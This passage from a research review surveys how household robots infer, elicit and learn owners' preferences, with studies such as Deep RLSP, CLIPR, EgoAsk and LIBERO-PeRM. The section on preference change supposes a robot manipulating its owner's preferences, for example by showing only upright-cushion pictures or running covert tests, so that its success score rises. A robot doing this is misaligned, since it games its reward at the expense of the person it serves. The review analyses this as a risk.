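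People also live with things they dislike. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot can't easily infer from the mess how clean he would like the room to be. The paper also points out that several people usually shape the same space, while its model assumes only one. If one flatmate leaves shoes in the hall and the other lines them up every evening, a robot that assumes a single owner would wrongly conclude that both care about a tidy row.

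A room that has never contained a robot provides little evidence about how a robot should behave in it. The arrangement of the furniture may show that the owner wants a clear path to the window, but not whether she minds a robot crossing it while she is on the phone.

### Working backwards with learned models

RLSP can add up every history in a room of a few dozen squares, but not in a realistic environment. Lindner and colleagues therefore developed Deep RLSP, which samples histories by working backwards from the present. One neural network guesses the last action, and another guesses what the situation was before it. Repeating this takes the program several steps into the past. It then simulates forwards from that point, using a person who has the currently guessed reward, and compares the two:

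change in θ ∝ (features going backwards) − (features going forwards)

If the program guesses that the owner wants the vase broken, the forward simulation breaks it. The backward simulation has to begin with the vase intact, so the program lowers the reward for breaking it.

Deep RLSP can also learn its features, using a network that encodes each state as 30 numbers and can reconstruct the state from them. It learns the features separately from the reward, because a network that learned both from one observed state might learn to reward only that exact state.

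The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah and a one-legged hopper. They trained a controller with the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP only a single moment from its movement. They also tried a simpler method, which rewards the body for staying similar to the observed moment and doesn't account for how it got there.

| Task | Controller trained with the true reward | Deep RLSP, one state | Staying similar, one state |
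|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The simpler method had the higher average in three of the four tasks. Each observed state included joint speeds, so a single moment of running already revealed most of the controller's goal. Each average comes from only three runs. For the pole, the standard error is almost as large as the average, which suggests that one run succeeded and two failed.

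Simulating the past did help with less obvious behaviour. From a single state of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forwards, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. The simpler method produced nothing similar. A jumping movement was harder, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match it fairly closely.

Deep RLSP also behaved correctly in all of Shah and colleagues' rooms where the original algorithm had done so. The simpler method failed in several of them, and in the battery room it inferred that nobody should use up the batteries. For these rooms, Lindner and colleagues went back to hand-chosen features, because a network cannot identify one particular square as an important door. The experiments most like a home therefore still relied on a person to decide which features mattered, although learned features had worked for moving bodies.

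The program still needs a simulator of the environment, and the researchers could work back only ten steps. When they tried 30, errors in the backward models built up and the results got worse. Ten steps cover only a brief moment of a cheetah's run, but an owner may have arranged her living room over many years.

### How people interpret what others leave behind

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger tested how people make this kind of inference. They showed 40 people 23 pictures of simple rooms with up to three doors and a goal in each of three corners. The only sign that anyone had been there was a small pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged which goal the person had been heading for and, where there was more than one door, which one the person had used. Their answers had a correlation of 0.94 with those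 of a model that, like RLSP, adds up the paths that could have left the crumbs where they were. The model was also uncertain about the same rooms as the participants. This suggests that people reconstruct events in a similar way, but it doesn't show that their conclusions about real rooms are right, since no real person had left the crumbs.

RLSP assumes that the owner has finished arranging the room when the robot sees it, which is often untrue in a home. If a robot took the child's half-built railway as finished, it might conclude that the child wants it left that way. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) allows for unfinished work with a model that assumes the observer might have arrived at any point, and considers histories of every length instead of a fixed number of steps. In one test, somebody spelling a word with lettered blocks has to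 leave before finishing, and the program infers the intended word and which blocks the person had touched.

The method borrows from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most rays leaving a lamp never reach the camera. Most imagined histories likewise never reach the observed state, so Chandra and colleagues start from that state and trace paths back. Ten samples for each possible goal were enough in a small grid where an earlier method needed more than 300,000. The program's answers agreed well with those of 200 people. However, the program has to check every possible goal in turn, which is manageable for a short list of words but not for everything a child might be building.

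The effort behind an arrangement can help a robot decide what to leave alone. Twenty pieces of toy train track rarely join up by accident, so somebody probably wanted them that way, whereas socks end up on the floor whether or not anyone wants them there. In their review *Traces of Our Past*, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that even infants associate order with somebody having been there. Adults don't make this inference when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. A robot would need the same knowledge of physics to tell a stack of books from a heap that slid into the corner.

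People also arrange objects to tell others something. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner give the example of a small item left on a seat to show that the seat is taken. The item doesn't block the seat, so its owner relies on others to work out why it is there. In a home, a letter propped against the kettle may be a reminder to post it. A robot that considers only where things belong would file the letter away. It would also throw out the empty snack items that one of Lee and colleagues' participants used to keep track of medicine.

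*A room with a cue* (2002) found that independent observers who saw only a person's bedroom or office formed similar impressions of the occupant's personality. But such impressions are of limited use to a robot, which has to decide what to do with particular objects, such as a mug.

### Real arrangements and photographs

Shah et al. and Lindner et al. used only simulated owners. The closest test with real people's belongings used shelves, fridges and cabinets that Ramachandruni and Chernova had people arrange. One of the programs they tested, ConSOR, uses only the objects already in place to predict where the remaining ones should go. It put 37% of objects where the person had, and 31% when the type of furniture was not in its training data. ContextSortLM, which also had the person's five other arrangements, reached 59%.

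ContextSortLM runs on a large language model and ConSOR is a smaller, specially trained program, so this gap does not measure how much the earlier arrangements helped. ConSOR did better when more objects were already in place. On shelves that already held eight or more objects, its errors were comparable to those of the TidyBot version, which relied on one earlier arrangement instead. The people who judged the results also found little difference between the two. Depending on the furniture, 24% to 29% of them thought ConSOR's arrangement matched the person's preferences perfectly, compared with 21% to 27% for TidyBot's.

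ConSOR uses only the arrangement itself, not how it came about. ContextSortLM has the same weakness and can mistake a coffee mug absent-mindedly left in the fridge for a preference. A program that simulated the past could treat one mug in the fridge as a mistake and six as deliberate, because its model of the person allows for mistakes.

Models that interpret images could supply some of the knowledge that Shah and colleagues had to build in by hand. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) tested several on 70 photographs of indoor scenes, and most of them identified the type of room more than 97% of the time. But the robot uses images only to recognise its surroundings. It gets preferences from what users say, which a language model translates into weights for the robot's objectives. Sun and colleagues' tidying system does look at what the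 containers in a room hold, but its test did not cover personal preferences.

The original example would also matter less if the robot had a model with general knowledge. Such a model could presumably predict that vases break and that most people want them intact, so the robot could protect the distant vase without evidence from Alice's walks. Looking at the room would matter more where households differ or the usual rule is wrong. The novel left face down on the sofa is one such case, although a robot could not tell from the book whether its owner put it down an hour ago or gave up on it last month.

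## Robots that ask questions about preferences

A robot that finds a novel face down on the sofa can ask its owner whether she is still reading it, and she can answer in a word. But every question interrupts her, and some will be about things she has never decided.

### Rules written after a conversation

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) uses a large language model to question users, a job that people did in the interviews with older adults about household tasks. Its system, CLIPR, handles requests that several actions would satisfy. For example, iced tea, water and coffee all fit a request for a drink to go with a sandwich, but the user may want only one of them.

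CLIPR starts with about ten example requests, each listing possible actions but not which one the user would choose. The language model looks for properties on which the actions differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks about one that the conversation hasn't covered. It repeats this analysis after each answer. The conversation ends when the model judges that it has enough information or when it reaches a message limit, which was ten questions in the main experiments.

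The model then turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules. One user wanted drinks cold, avoided caffeine after 2 p.m. and liked sweet things but was on a diet. That user's rules included "Always serve drinks cold" and a preference for healthy snacks over indulgent ones. The model reads the rules with every later request before picking an action.

A short conversation can produce wrong or incomplete rules, so CLIPR also monitors how well they work. The user accepts or rejects each action, and CLIPR calculates the share accepted in each batch. It investigates when this share falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average so far. Suppose the user accepts 9, 8, 9 and 8 actions in four batches of ten, then only 6 in the fifth. The average over all five batches is 8 and the standard deviation is about 1.1, so the fifth batch is 2 below the average, which exceeds the threshold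 of about 1.6. The model then checks whether a gap in the rules could explain the failures. If so, it asks the user a question and may propose a revision. CLIPR adopts the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on requests it has already handled.

This check only detects a drop in accuracy. CLIPR always considers asking a question after the first batch, but rules that are wrong half the time in every batch would never trigger another question. The check also requires the user to judge every action, which would be a chore in a real home.

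### Simulated users and real ones

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of written household tasks. None of the sets included one person's consistent choices, so the researchers invented a user for each. The user in the tidying task, for example, keeps each kind of object in the place the original annotators most often accepted for it. Another language model simulated these users in the conversations.

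The researchers compared CLIPR with eight alternatives, including TidyBot's method of summarising examples. Another, GATE, asks open questions but works from the raw conversation instead of writing rules. CIPHER learns after each decision by comparing its choice with the one the user wanted. The table shows the share of choices that matched the invented user's preferences, averaged over several language models.

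| Method | Vague kitchen requests | Where to put objects | Which object to fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| Examples with the correct answers | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| TidyBot | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| CIPHER (better of two versions) | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| GATE | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

CLIPR needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. Many of the rules also worked with a different model, so an owner might be able to replace the robot's model without answering the questions again. In another test, the simulated user gave misleading answers to the follow-up questions, and CLIPR accepted only 8 of the 33 resulting revisions.

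The simulated users were ideal for this method because they had no tacit preferences and never misjudged themselves. They were told that their profile contained everything they knew about themselves, and that they should express no strong preference about anything else. The benchmarks therefore test whether CLIPR can recover a written list of preferences by asking about it.

Hyk and Saisubramanian ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. On requests similar to the examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On less familiar requests, CLIPR scored 87.3%, GATE 85.3% and CIPHER 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE could be due to chance. Participants found CLIPR less effortful and less frustrating, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately.

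With a simulated user, GATE got all the familiar requests right and CLIPR got 94.6% right. With real people, GATE's accuracy was 30 percentage points lower and CLIPR's was about 11 points lower. GATE had more turns with the simulated user, which may explain part of its drop, but people probably also gave vaguer answers than a program with a complete profile. The study scored all three methods against a fixed preference profile so that changes of mind could not affect the comparison. The paper does not explain how the researchers obtained this profile. If they assigned it, participants were conveying preferences they had been given, as in QuickLAP's driving study.

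### What the conversation adds

A conversation helps with two of the five reasons written rules fail. A user can reveal an unstated preference for cold drinks when asked about temperature, and she can reject a bad action to correct a rule whose consequences she did not foresee. The warehouse participants could do neither while drawing their rules.

The result is still a list of rules, and it can lose part of what the user said. The user who avoided caffeine after 2 p.m. was given a rule against it after lunch, which would forbid a coffee at one o'clock. Applying the rules also takes judgement. In another of the paper's examples, a user with the same rule asks for a drink at 3 p.m. and the model must choose between hot coffee, iced tea and cola. It picks the iced tea, calling it "non-caffeinated style", although iced tea normally contains caffeine. All three drinks probably broke the rule,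 and a considerate person would have pointed that out or offered water.

The approval of 29 participants is also weaker evidence than it seems. People in the warehouse study were satisfied with their rules too until they saw the routes. Similarly, someone who reads and approves a rule that drinks should always be cold may not want a cold drink when they have a sore throat.

CLIPR still has the most trouble with tacit preferences, because it can ask only about properties that the language model can name. It might learn something useful by asking the owner whether she wants her cushions upright or flat. But if she can't say what makes the room look impersonal, allowing a hundred messages instead of ten would make little difference.

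### When answering is hard work

Giving feedback can be physically exhausting for people with severe motor impairments. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared three ways of finding out how ten adults with partial or complete paralysis wanted an assistive robot to behave. The participants were 45 years old on average and scored an average of 48 out of 91 on a standard measure of physical independence. They watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen and bringing them to a person. The researchers wanted to learn how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stop.

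| Method | What participants did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s on average |
| Pairwise comparisons | Picked the better of two configurations, up to 153 times | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 comparisons |
| Free comments | Watched the task in stages and spoke or typed their reactions | 6 min 16 s on average |

Eighteen configurations produce 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs. Comparing them all would have taken nearly two hours at the participants' pace of about 44 seconds per pair.

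Participants also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard survey of mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Free comments did better than comparisons on every scale. They were also less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, and participants felt they had performed better with them. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire, because one person was still exhausted from the comparisons they had just finished. Without that person, comments did better on these scales too. Shankar and colleagues call the reduction in workload significant but report no statistical test, and with ten participants one tired person can change an average noticeably.

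The comparison method was also easy to beat because it did not use earlier answers to choose each pair. The warehouse program did, so it asked for at most 20 comparisons. Shankar and colleagues argue that even methods like this would be too demanding for this group, which is plausible, but they did not test one.

The questionnaire was the quickest method, so the case for comments depends partly on what they can express. Someone might prefer fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, yet hate a fast, silent robot because it startles her. Separate questions about speed and sound would still produce a fast, silent robot. In a free comment, she can explain that speed is fine as long as she can hear the robot coming. Researchers also have to write new questions for every new thing a robot can do, whereas people can comment on anything they see.

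A language model turns a comment into settings by first combining it with the person's medical background and the current stage of the task. It sorts this information using a framework from occupational therapy, which separates, for example, a physical limitation from a need to feel safe. Then it writes a default for each setting, any exceptions and the reason for them. For someone who disliked having the robot in their personal space after a stroke, the model set the default distance to medium, but to high when the robot approached their side.

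Next, the model converts these statements into decision trees. A tree for distance might check whether the robot is approaching the person and choose "high" or "medium" accordingly. The system repeats the whole process ten times. A second language model scores each result on whether every question tests one observable condition, whether the branches are distinct and whether every path ends in a permitted setting. The system selects the best set, and a person reviews the case if none of the ten is perfect.

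Two experts traced all 42 written preferences into the final trees and found no errors. Participants mostly thought the settings suited them, and three occupational therapists generally judged them safe and faithful to the comments. The therapists noted that the system could not adapt by itself, for example by making fewer announcements as a person grew used to the robot. Shankar and colleagues did not compare these settings with those from the other two methods, because the comparisons were incomplete. The study therefore supports comments as an easier way to get acceptable settings, but it does not show that they produce better settings than the other methods.

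Some comments were only four words long. A person who says "too fast" gives the robot useful information about speed but none about distance. The robot then has to decide whether to assume the distance is acceptable or ask another question.

### A budget for annoyance

Gucsi, Tarapore and colleagues, in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, had earlier proposed limiting how much an office robot may annoy people with questions. The robot tries to learn how much each worker would like each task at each time of day, on a scale from 1 to 10. With 7 tasks, 8 time slots and 10 workers, that makes 560 ratings, far more than anybody would want to supply.

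The budget formula, which comes from a doctoral thesis, starts by adding up the effort of the questions so far, with older questions counting for less:

N = Σ c(q) × 0.95^e(q)

Here c(q) is the effort of answering question q, and e(q) is the number of questions the robot has asked since. Three questions with an effort of 1 give N = 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 2.85. The total annoyance also depends on w, the person's willingness to answer on a scale from 0 to 10:

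annoyance = (10 − w) + (gᴺ − 1) / (g − 1), where g = 1.26 − 0.05w

The first term is the cost of disturbing the person at all. The second grows faster and faster for an unwilling person and levels off for a willing one. For questions with an effort of 1, the formula gives these totals:

| Willingness | After three questions | After six questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
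| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

With a budget of 14, the robot could ask the least willing person only three questions, while the other two could easily answer six.

To choose its questions, the robot fills in the missing numbers using three statistical methods, all of which rely on patterns such as two workers having similar tastes. It measures uncertainty as the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. Estimates of 3, 5 and 9 for how much somebody wants a drink at ten o'clock give an uncertainty of 6, while estimates of 4, 5 and 5 for emptying the bin at noon give only 1. The robot looks for the set of questions that covers the most uncertainty within the budget. The best version asks one question, updates all its estimates and chooses again. It typically needed 3 to 6 questions per user, compared with 7 to 11 when the questions were chosen all at once or at random.

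Gucsi and colleagues tested this in a simulated office with simulated workers, so they did not measure real annoyance. Real people might mind a single badly timed question more than five at a convenient moment, and the formula does not take timing into account. It also leaves out how much an answer matters. The three methods could produce very different results for something the worker hardly cares about, and the robot would use its budget asking about it. A home robot would do better to weight uncertainty by the harm a wrong guess could cause, for example by asking about the stove before the cushions.

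### Asking at the right moment

*EgoAsk* focuses more on timing. The user wears smart glasses that share her view with a household robot, which learns who owns particular objects, what they are for and where they go. When she handles an object, the system looks up that kind of object in a catalogue of household tasks and keeps the tasks the robot can do. A language model then works out what personal information those tasks would require and removes anything the robot has already learned. It scores each remaining gap from 0 to 2 on both relevance to what she is doing and usefulness to the robot, then multiplies the two scores.

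Suppose the user is drinking from a mug, and the robot doesn't know what she usually drinks from it or whether guests may use it. The first gap might score 2 for relevance and 2 for usefulness, which multiply to 4. The second might score 1 and 2, which multiply to 2. The robot asks about the drink because that gap scores higher. A gap that scores 0 on either scale never leads to a question, because its product is 0.

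In a mock home, 18 people aged 19 to 33 tidied three sets of five objects. In one round they chose what to tell the robot, in another the robot asked questions afterwards, and in the third it asked while they worked. They then rated several kinds of burden from 1 to 7.

| Burden | User decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
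| Working out what the robot still needs | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload hardly differed, but it came from different sources. When the robot asked questions, people didn't have to guess what information it needed, and when it asked during the task, they didn't have to remember what they had done. The statistical evidence for the increase in interruption was weaker. Eleven people preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to choose what to teach.

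The interviews also show why a robot should ask about unstated preferences. One participant said they "basically wouldn't say" on their own how they used a laptop or where they kept it. Others wanted more control over the exchange. One person complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer but not what it had remembered. Another couldn't tell whether the robot had left some things out because they were unimportant or because it had overlooked them.

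The participants did not own the objects, though, and the researchers asked them to treat the room as their home and the objects as their own. One person answered by thinking of similar things at home, and others may have made up a usual purpose for a cup they had never used. Any made-up answers would have looked the same as real habits in the robot's memory.

### When there is no answer yet

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from research on decision-making that people often form a preference while they are answering a question about it. This gives reason to doubt the assumption, shared by every method so far in this section, that the person already has an answer which the right question will uncover. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent.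 Their preferences can also differ depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Choosing something can make people like it more afterwards, mostly when they had no strong preference beforehand. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people about their preferences influences how those preferences form.

If that is right, the options a robot offers will influence a new owner's answer when it asks how close it may come to her at dinner.

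Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested how often people have no answer ready. Their study involved shopping for a sweater, not robots. Twenty-five people, most of them probably under 30, answered questions about ten features, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they did not care, or say they were unsure and ask for either examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help could answer again after receiving it.

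Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Apart from gender, none of the ten features was easy for everyone or difficult in the same way for everyone.

Saracay and colleagues propose that a program should help people form preferences, not just ask about them. They distinguish features that people can answer questions about straight away, features they have to see first, and features they have to learn about first. Likewise, a robot's owner might know at once that the robot should stay out of the bedroom, but need to watch it pass before deciding how close it may come, and need an explanation before deciding whether it should store pictures of her home.

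The researchers counted any written answer after the help as a preference, a generous definition that the percentages depend on. Some people may have written something because the form had asked them twice. A comparison group that answered the same question again without help would have shown how much the examples and explanations contributed. The researchers did not check whether participants held the same view a week later or used it when buying a sweater.

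Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark in which language models recommend clothes, films and books to simulated shoppers, whose answers depend on the kind of help the model has given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all of the shopper's preferences at the start. When it had to elicit them in a conversation of up to five turns, the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% in these conversations for any of the three kinds of product. All the models asked questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features.

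The benchmark simplifies how people form preferences. Every shopper has a target item, which a real customer once bought or rated highly, and the correct preference for each feature is whatever that item has. Examples and explanations can make the shopper aware of these preferences but cannot change them. Because the preferences exist from the start, they are closer to what this report calls unstated or tacit preferences than to constructed ones.

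*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) criticises the common assumption that users already know what a robot can do. It treats customising a robot as exploring its possible behaviours, and uses people's exploration to learn which features they care about. This suits a new owner who has never seen a robot hand over a cup, but it also gives whoever selects the behaviours she sees some influence over what she will want.

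### When a robot changes what it is learning

Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that a robot which adapts to people's preferences will also change those preferences. The robot learns what a person likes and adjusts its behaviour. The person responds by behaving differently, and people often come to prefer what they have been doing. Franklin and Ashton consider the risk greater for robots than for software on a screen because people react to a physical robot socially. In studies they cite, people followed health instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots.

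This evidence is mostly about behaviour. Franklin and Ashton's claim that any change in behaviour caused by a robot leads to new preferences is too strong. Someone who lifts her feet for a robot vacuum cleaner every day may never come to like doing so. But a weaker claim is enough for the argument, because household robots often deal with the weak, unsettled preferences that Kanwal and Tran describe as easiest to change.

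A robot that asks about preferences can also have an incentive to change them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it succeeds 95% of the time at setting a cushion upright but only 60% of the time at laying one flat against the arm of the sofa. Its designers reward it for how often its owner gets the arrangement she wants. If she switches from wanting the cushion flat to wanting it upright, the robot's score rises from 60% to 95% without it getting any better at handling cushions. Even without being programmed to persuade her, a robot that experiments with different ways of asking could learn that showing her pictures of upright cushions raises its score.

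*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes help from manipulation. It defines manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them mainly towards the goals of the system or its designers, at the expense of what they would want on reflection. Influence can be acceptable if it serves people's own goals, is transparent and leaves them free to refuse.

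A robot meets all three conditions if it shows the owner photographs of both arrangements, tells her that it is better at one of them and accepts "neither" as an answer. Showing her only upright cushions because they are easier for the robot would meet none of the conditions.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal their goals. A home robot might put a clean mug down halfway between two cupboards to see which one its owner chooses. This could save her a question and serve her own goals. But if she doesn't notice the experiment, it isn't transparent and she has no chance to refuse. The technique also works when the robot is competing with the person, and then the information helps her opponent. Telling her in advance that the robot sometimes runs such tests would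 remove much of the objection, at least when the stakes are as low as where a mug goes.

The test is harder to apply to constructed preferences, because if the owner has no view about cushions, the robot cannot compare its influence with what she wanted beforehand. Kanwal and Tran's layered account of preferences offers a partial solution by distinguishing passing wants from practical goals, longer-term commitments and values. The owner may have no opinion about the cushions but still want to read on the sofa in the evening and have a home that feels lived in. A robot that helps her find an arrangement for reading serves a goal she already had, even if her preference for it is new.

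These deeper goals can change too, and the robot's measurements may not reveal it. Andriella and colleagues point out that a system can look more successful as its model of the user becomes fixed. If the robot sets the cushions upright every day and the owner eventually stops moving them, it records fewer corrections and grows more confident, whether she has come to like them that way or has given up. The paper recommends measuring people's independence and confidence over time, and judging a robot's influence against their own goals instead of their engagement with the robot.

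Designers could also test for influence directly by showing half of a group of new owners the flat cushion first and the other half the upright one. If each half mostly ends up preferring the cushion it saw first, the robot's choice of order has produced the preference. The sweater study could have included a similar test by varying the examples. With a single owner, the robot could repeat the question a month later with the order reversed.

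## Training a robot's control model to follow one person's preferences

A robot may have learned by asking that its owner wants a mug picked up by the handle, but it still has to move its gripper to the handle. In many recent robots, a single trained network called a vision-language-action model controls the gripper. It takes in camera images and an instruction in words and produces the robot's next movements. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate recorded robot actions. The resulting model contains no editable list of rules about mugs.

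### Four places to keep a preference

The easiest way to give the model a preference is to include it in the instruction, as in "Put the mug on the table and hold it by the handle." This requires the user to be able to put her preference into words. Developers can also give the model a learned description of the user, which is a list of numbers calculated from her answers or past behaviour. Or they can train the model on examples, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it moves the way she prefers without a reminder.

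The remaining option is to keep the preference in a separate planner, outside the model. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints, which a robot must meet to complete its task, from soft ones, which it may break with a penalty. A robot helping a cook has to pass every ingredient in the recipe, but how often it opens the cupboards is a matter of preference. The warehouse rules worked similarly, with the penalty measured in seconds.

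Their simulated robot set a table for simulated users who differed in whether they wanted containers such as cupboards left open or closed, how many containers the robot should operate, and in what order it should do the jobs. A neural network identified all three preferences from ten pairwise comparisons in 65% of cases when the answers were fairly reliable (β = 10), but in only 22% at β = 1, which the researchers call a typical level of noise. A simpler method, which picked at random among the preferences that fitted all ten answers, fell from 53% to 7%.

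Narcomey and colleagues treated all three preferences as equally important, so the network learned what each user wanted but not how much inconvenience each preference was worth. The planner has the advantage that an owner could read "leave the cupboards closed" and delete it, but somebody must first define "cupboard" and "closed".

### Thirty-seven preferences with names

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language-action models follow preferences stated in words. It built on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, and used 37 preferences of three kinds.

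| Kind | Number | Examples | What the program checks | Plausibility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 8 | Speed up; keep away from the stove | The robot's path and speed | 9.25 |
| Skill | 14 | Pick up by the handle; push instead of lifting | Key positions and images of the grip | 8.50 |
| User profile | 15 | Prefer red objects; prefer dairy products | Which objects the robot moves | 7.73 |

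Every preference had to be expressible in words, fit the existing scenes, leave the goal of the task unchanged, work in several tasks or layouts, and allow automatic scoring.

To make the demonstrations, a model that interprets images and text edited the scene where necessary, for example by adding a red object of the same type. It then wrote two plans for the task, one that followed the preference and one that ignored it. A person demonstrated each new skill once, and a motion planner produced many variations from random starting positions. This yielded 40,800 recorded runs across 312 tasks. Reviewers inspected a sample, and a second group checked their work. The two groups initially disagreed on 11.8% of cases.

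Each run receives a satisfaction label d of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, which counts only if the robot also completes the task:

satisfaction = (1/N) Σ cₙdₙ

Here N is the number of runs, and cₙ is 1 if run n completed the task and 0 if not. Suppose four runs have labels of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.25, but the robot drops the mug in the second run. The score is (1 + 0 + 0.75 + 0.25)/4, or 50%.

### Following a preference on request

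Li and colleagues first tested six models that had not been trained on preferences. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of tasks completed and the second is the satisfaction score.

| Model | No preference (completed) | Motion | Skill | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 / 24.4 | 100 / 25.0 | 19.1 / 19.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 / 7.3 | 64.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
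| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 / 20.7 | 76.9 / 11.5 | 9.8 / 9.8 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 / 27.6 | 73.1 / 18.3 | 17.7 / 17.7 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 / 10.2 | 71.8 / 3.6 | 0 / 0 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 / 4.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The best model, π0.5, completed nearly every task with a motion or skill preference but mostly ignored the preference. Its satisfaction scores on these tasks are exactly a quarter of its completion rates, as they would be if every successful run had earned the lowest partial mark, 1/4. The scores therefore may not mean that the model followed the preference in one successful run out of four. The published overall satisfaction score for π0.5 is 37.9%, which is higher than its score for any of the three kinds of preference. An average can't be higher than every score that goes into it, so the separate scores are a safer guide.

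Training helped a great deal. The researchers adapted π0.5 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They trained it on preference examples alone, on a mixture of preference and ordinary LIBERO examples, or on ordinary examples followed by preference examples. All columns after the first show satisfaction.

| Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Motion | Skill | User profile | Preference only hinted at |
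|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference examples only | Not reported | 85.4% | 76.7% | 85.2% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds mixed | 91.0% | 66.1% | 89.3% | 91.3% | 70.1% |
| Ordinary first, then preferences | 52.3% | 67.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 68.3% |
| Preference examples only, tested in new layouts | Not reported | 43.4% | 26.9% | 20.6% | Not reported |

Mixing the examples preserved the model's ordinary abilities, though it made the model worse at motion preferences. Adding preferences afterwards left it unable to do nearly half of its ordinary tasks. All the methods did far better than the untrained model in familiar scenes. But when the objects were in a new layout, the model trained only on preference examples lost most of what it had learned about skills and user profiles. With a fixed number of demonstrations, spreading them over more layouts worked better than repeating them in fewer. Adding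 runs without the preference in the same layouts also helped, probably because they showed the model what the preference changed.

The last column covers prompts that give a reason instead of a preference. For example, "The mug just came out of the microwave" implies that the mug is too hot to touch, so the robot should take the handle. Responding correctly to such prompts comes closer to handling an unstated preference, and a score of 70% is encouraging. However, the correct response depends on the designers' interpretation. They treat "Guests will use them immediately" as a request for speed, but a host might equally want the robot to be careful.

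After learning two preferences separately, the model scored only 25% when it had to satisfy both. When a preference conflicted with the task, the model completed the task in 33.3% of runs, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. The benchmark does not test whether a robot would notice the conflict and ask its owner.

### Who has to be able to name the preference

Fifteen people rated the 37 preferences and their demonstrations. They gave average scores of 8.35 out of 10 for how plausible the preferences were in a real household and 9.11 for how closely the demonstrations resembled what a person would do. These ratings show that somebody might want a robot to pick things up by the handle, but not that any of the raters wanted this or would have been satisfied with a run that scored 1.

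Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out preferences a robot would have to infer, signals other than language, and preferences that are open-ended or change over time. They also note that the demonstrations may reflect the library of skills used to produce them, and that they ran no real-robot or long-term studies. Because every preference must be expressible in words, the benchmark excludes tacit preferences almost by definition. It is still a useful minimum test, because a robot that ignores "pick up by the handle" is unlikely to follow a preference nobody has told it about.

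A designer may, however, be able to name a preference that the user can't. For example, few passengers in Haselberger and colleagues' study noticed that the car they found most relaxing moved away from oncoming trucks, but the engineers could measure the movement precisely. A benchmark with measurable preferences could therefore test how well a robot learns tacit ones, if the robot received only people's choices and never the name of the preference.

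Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, developed a training method that would suit such a test. The robot attempts a task many times, and the user picks the attempts she likes best. The program then trains the model in two modes, one on her favourites and the other on all the successful attempts so far. When the robot acts, it exaggerates the difference between them:

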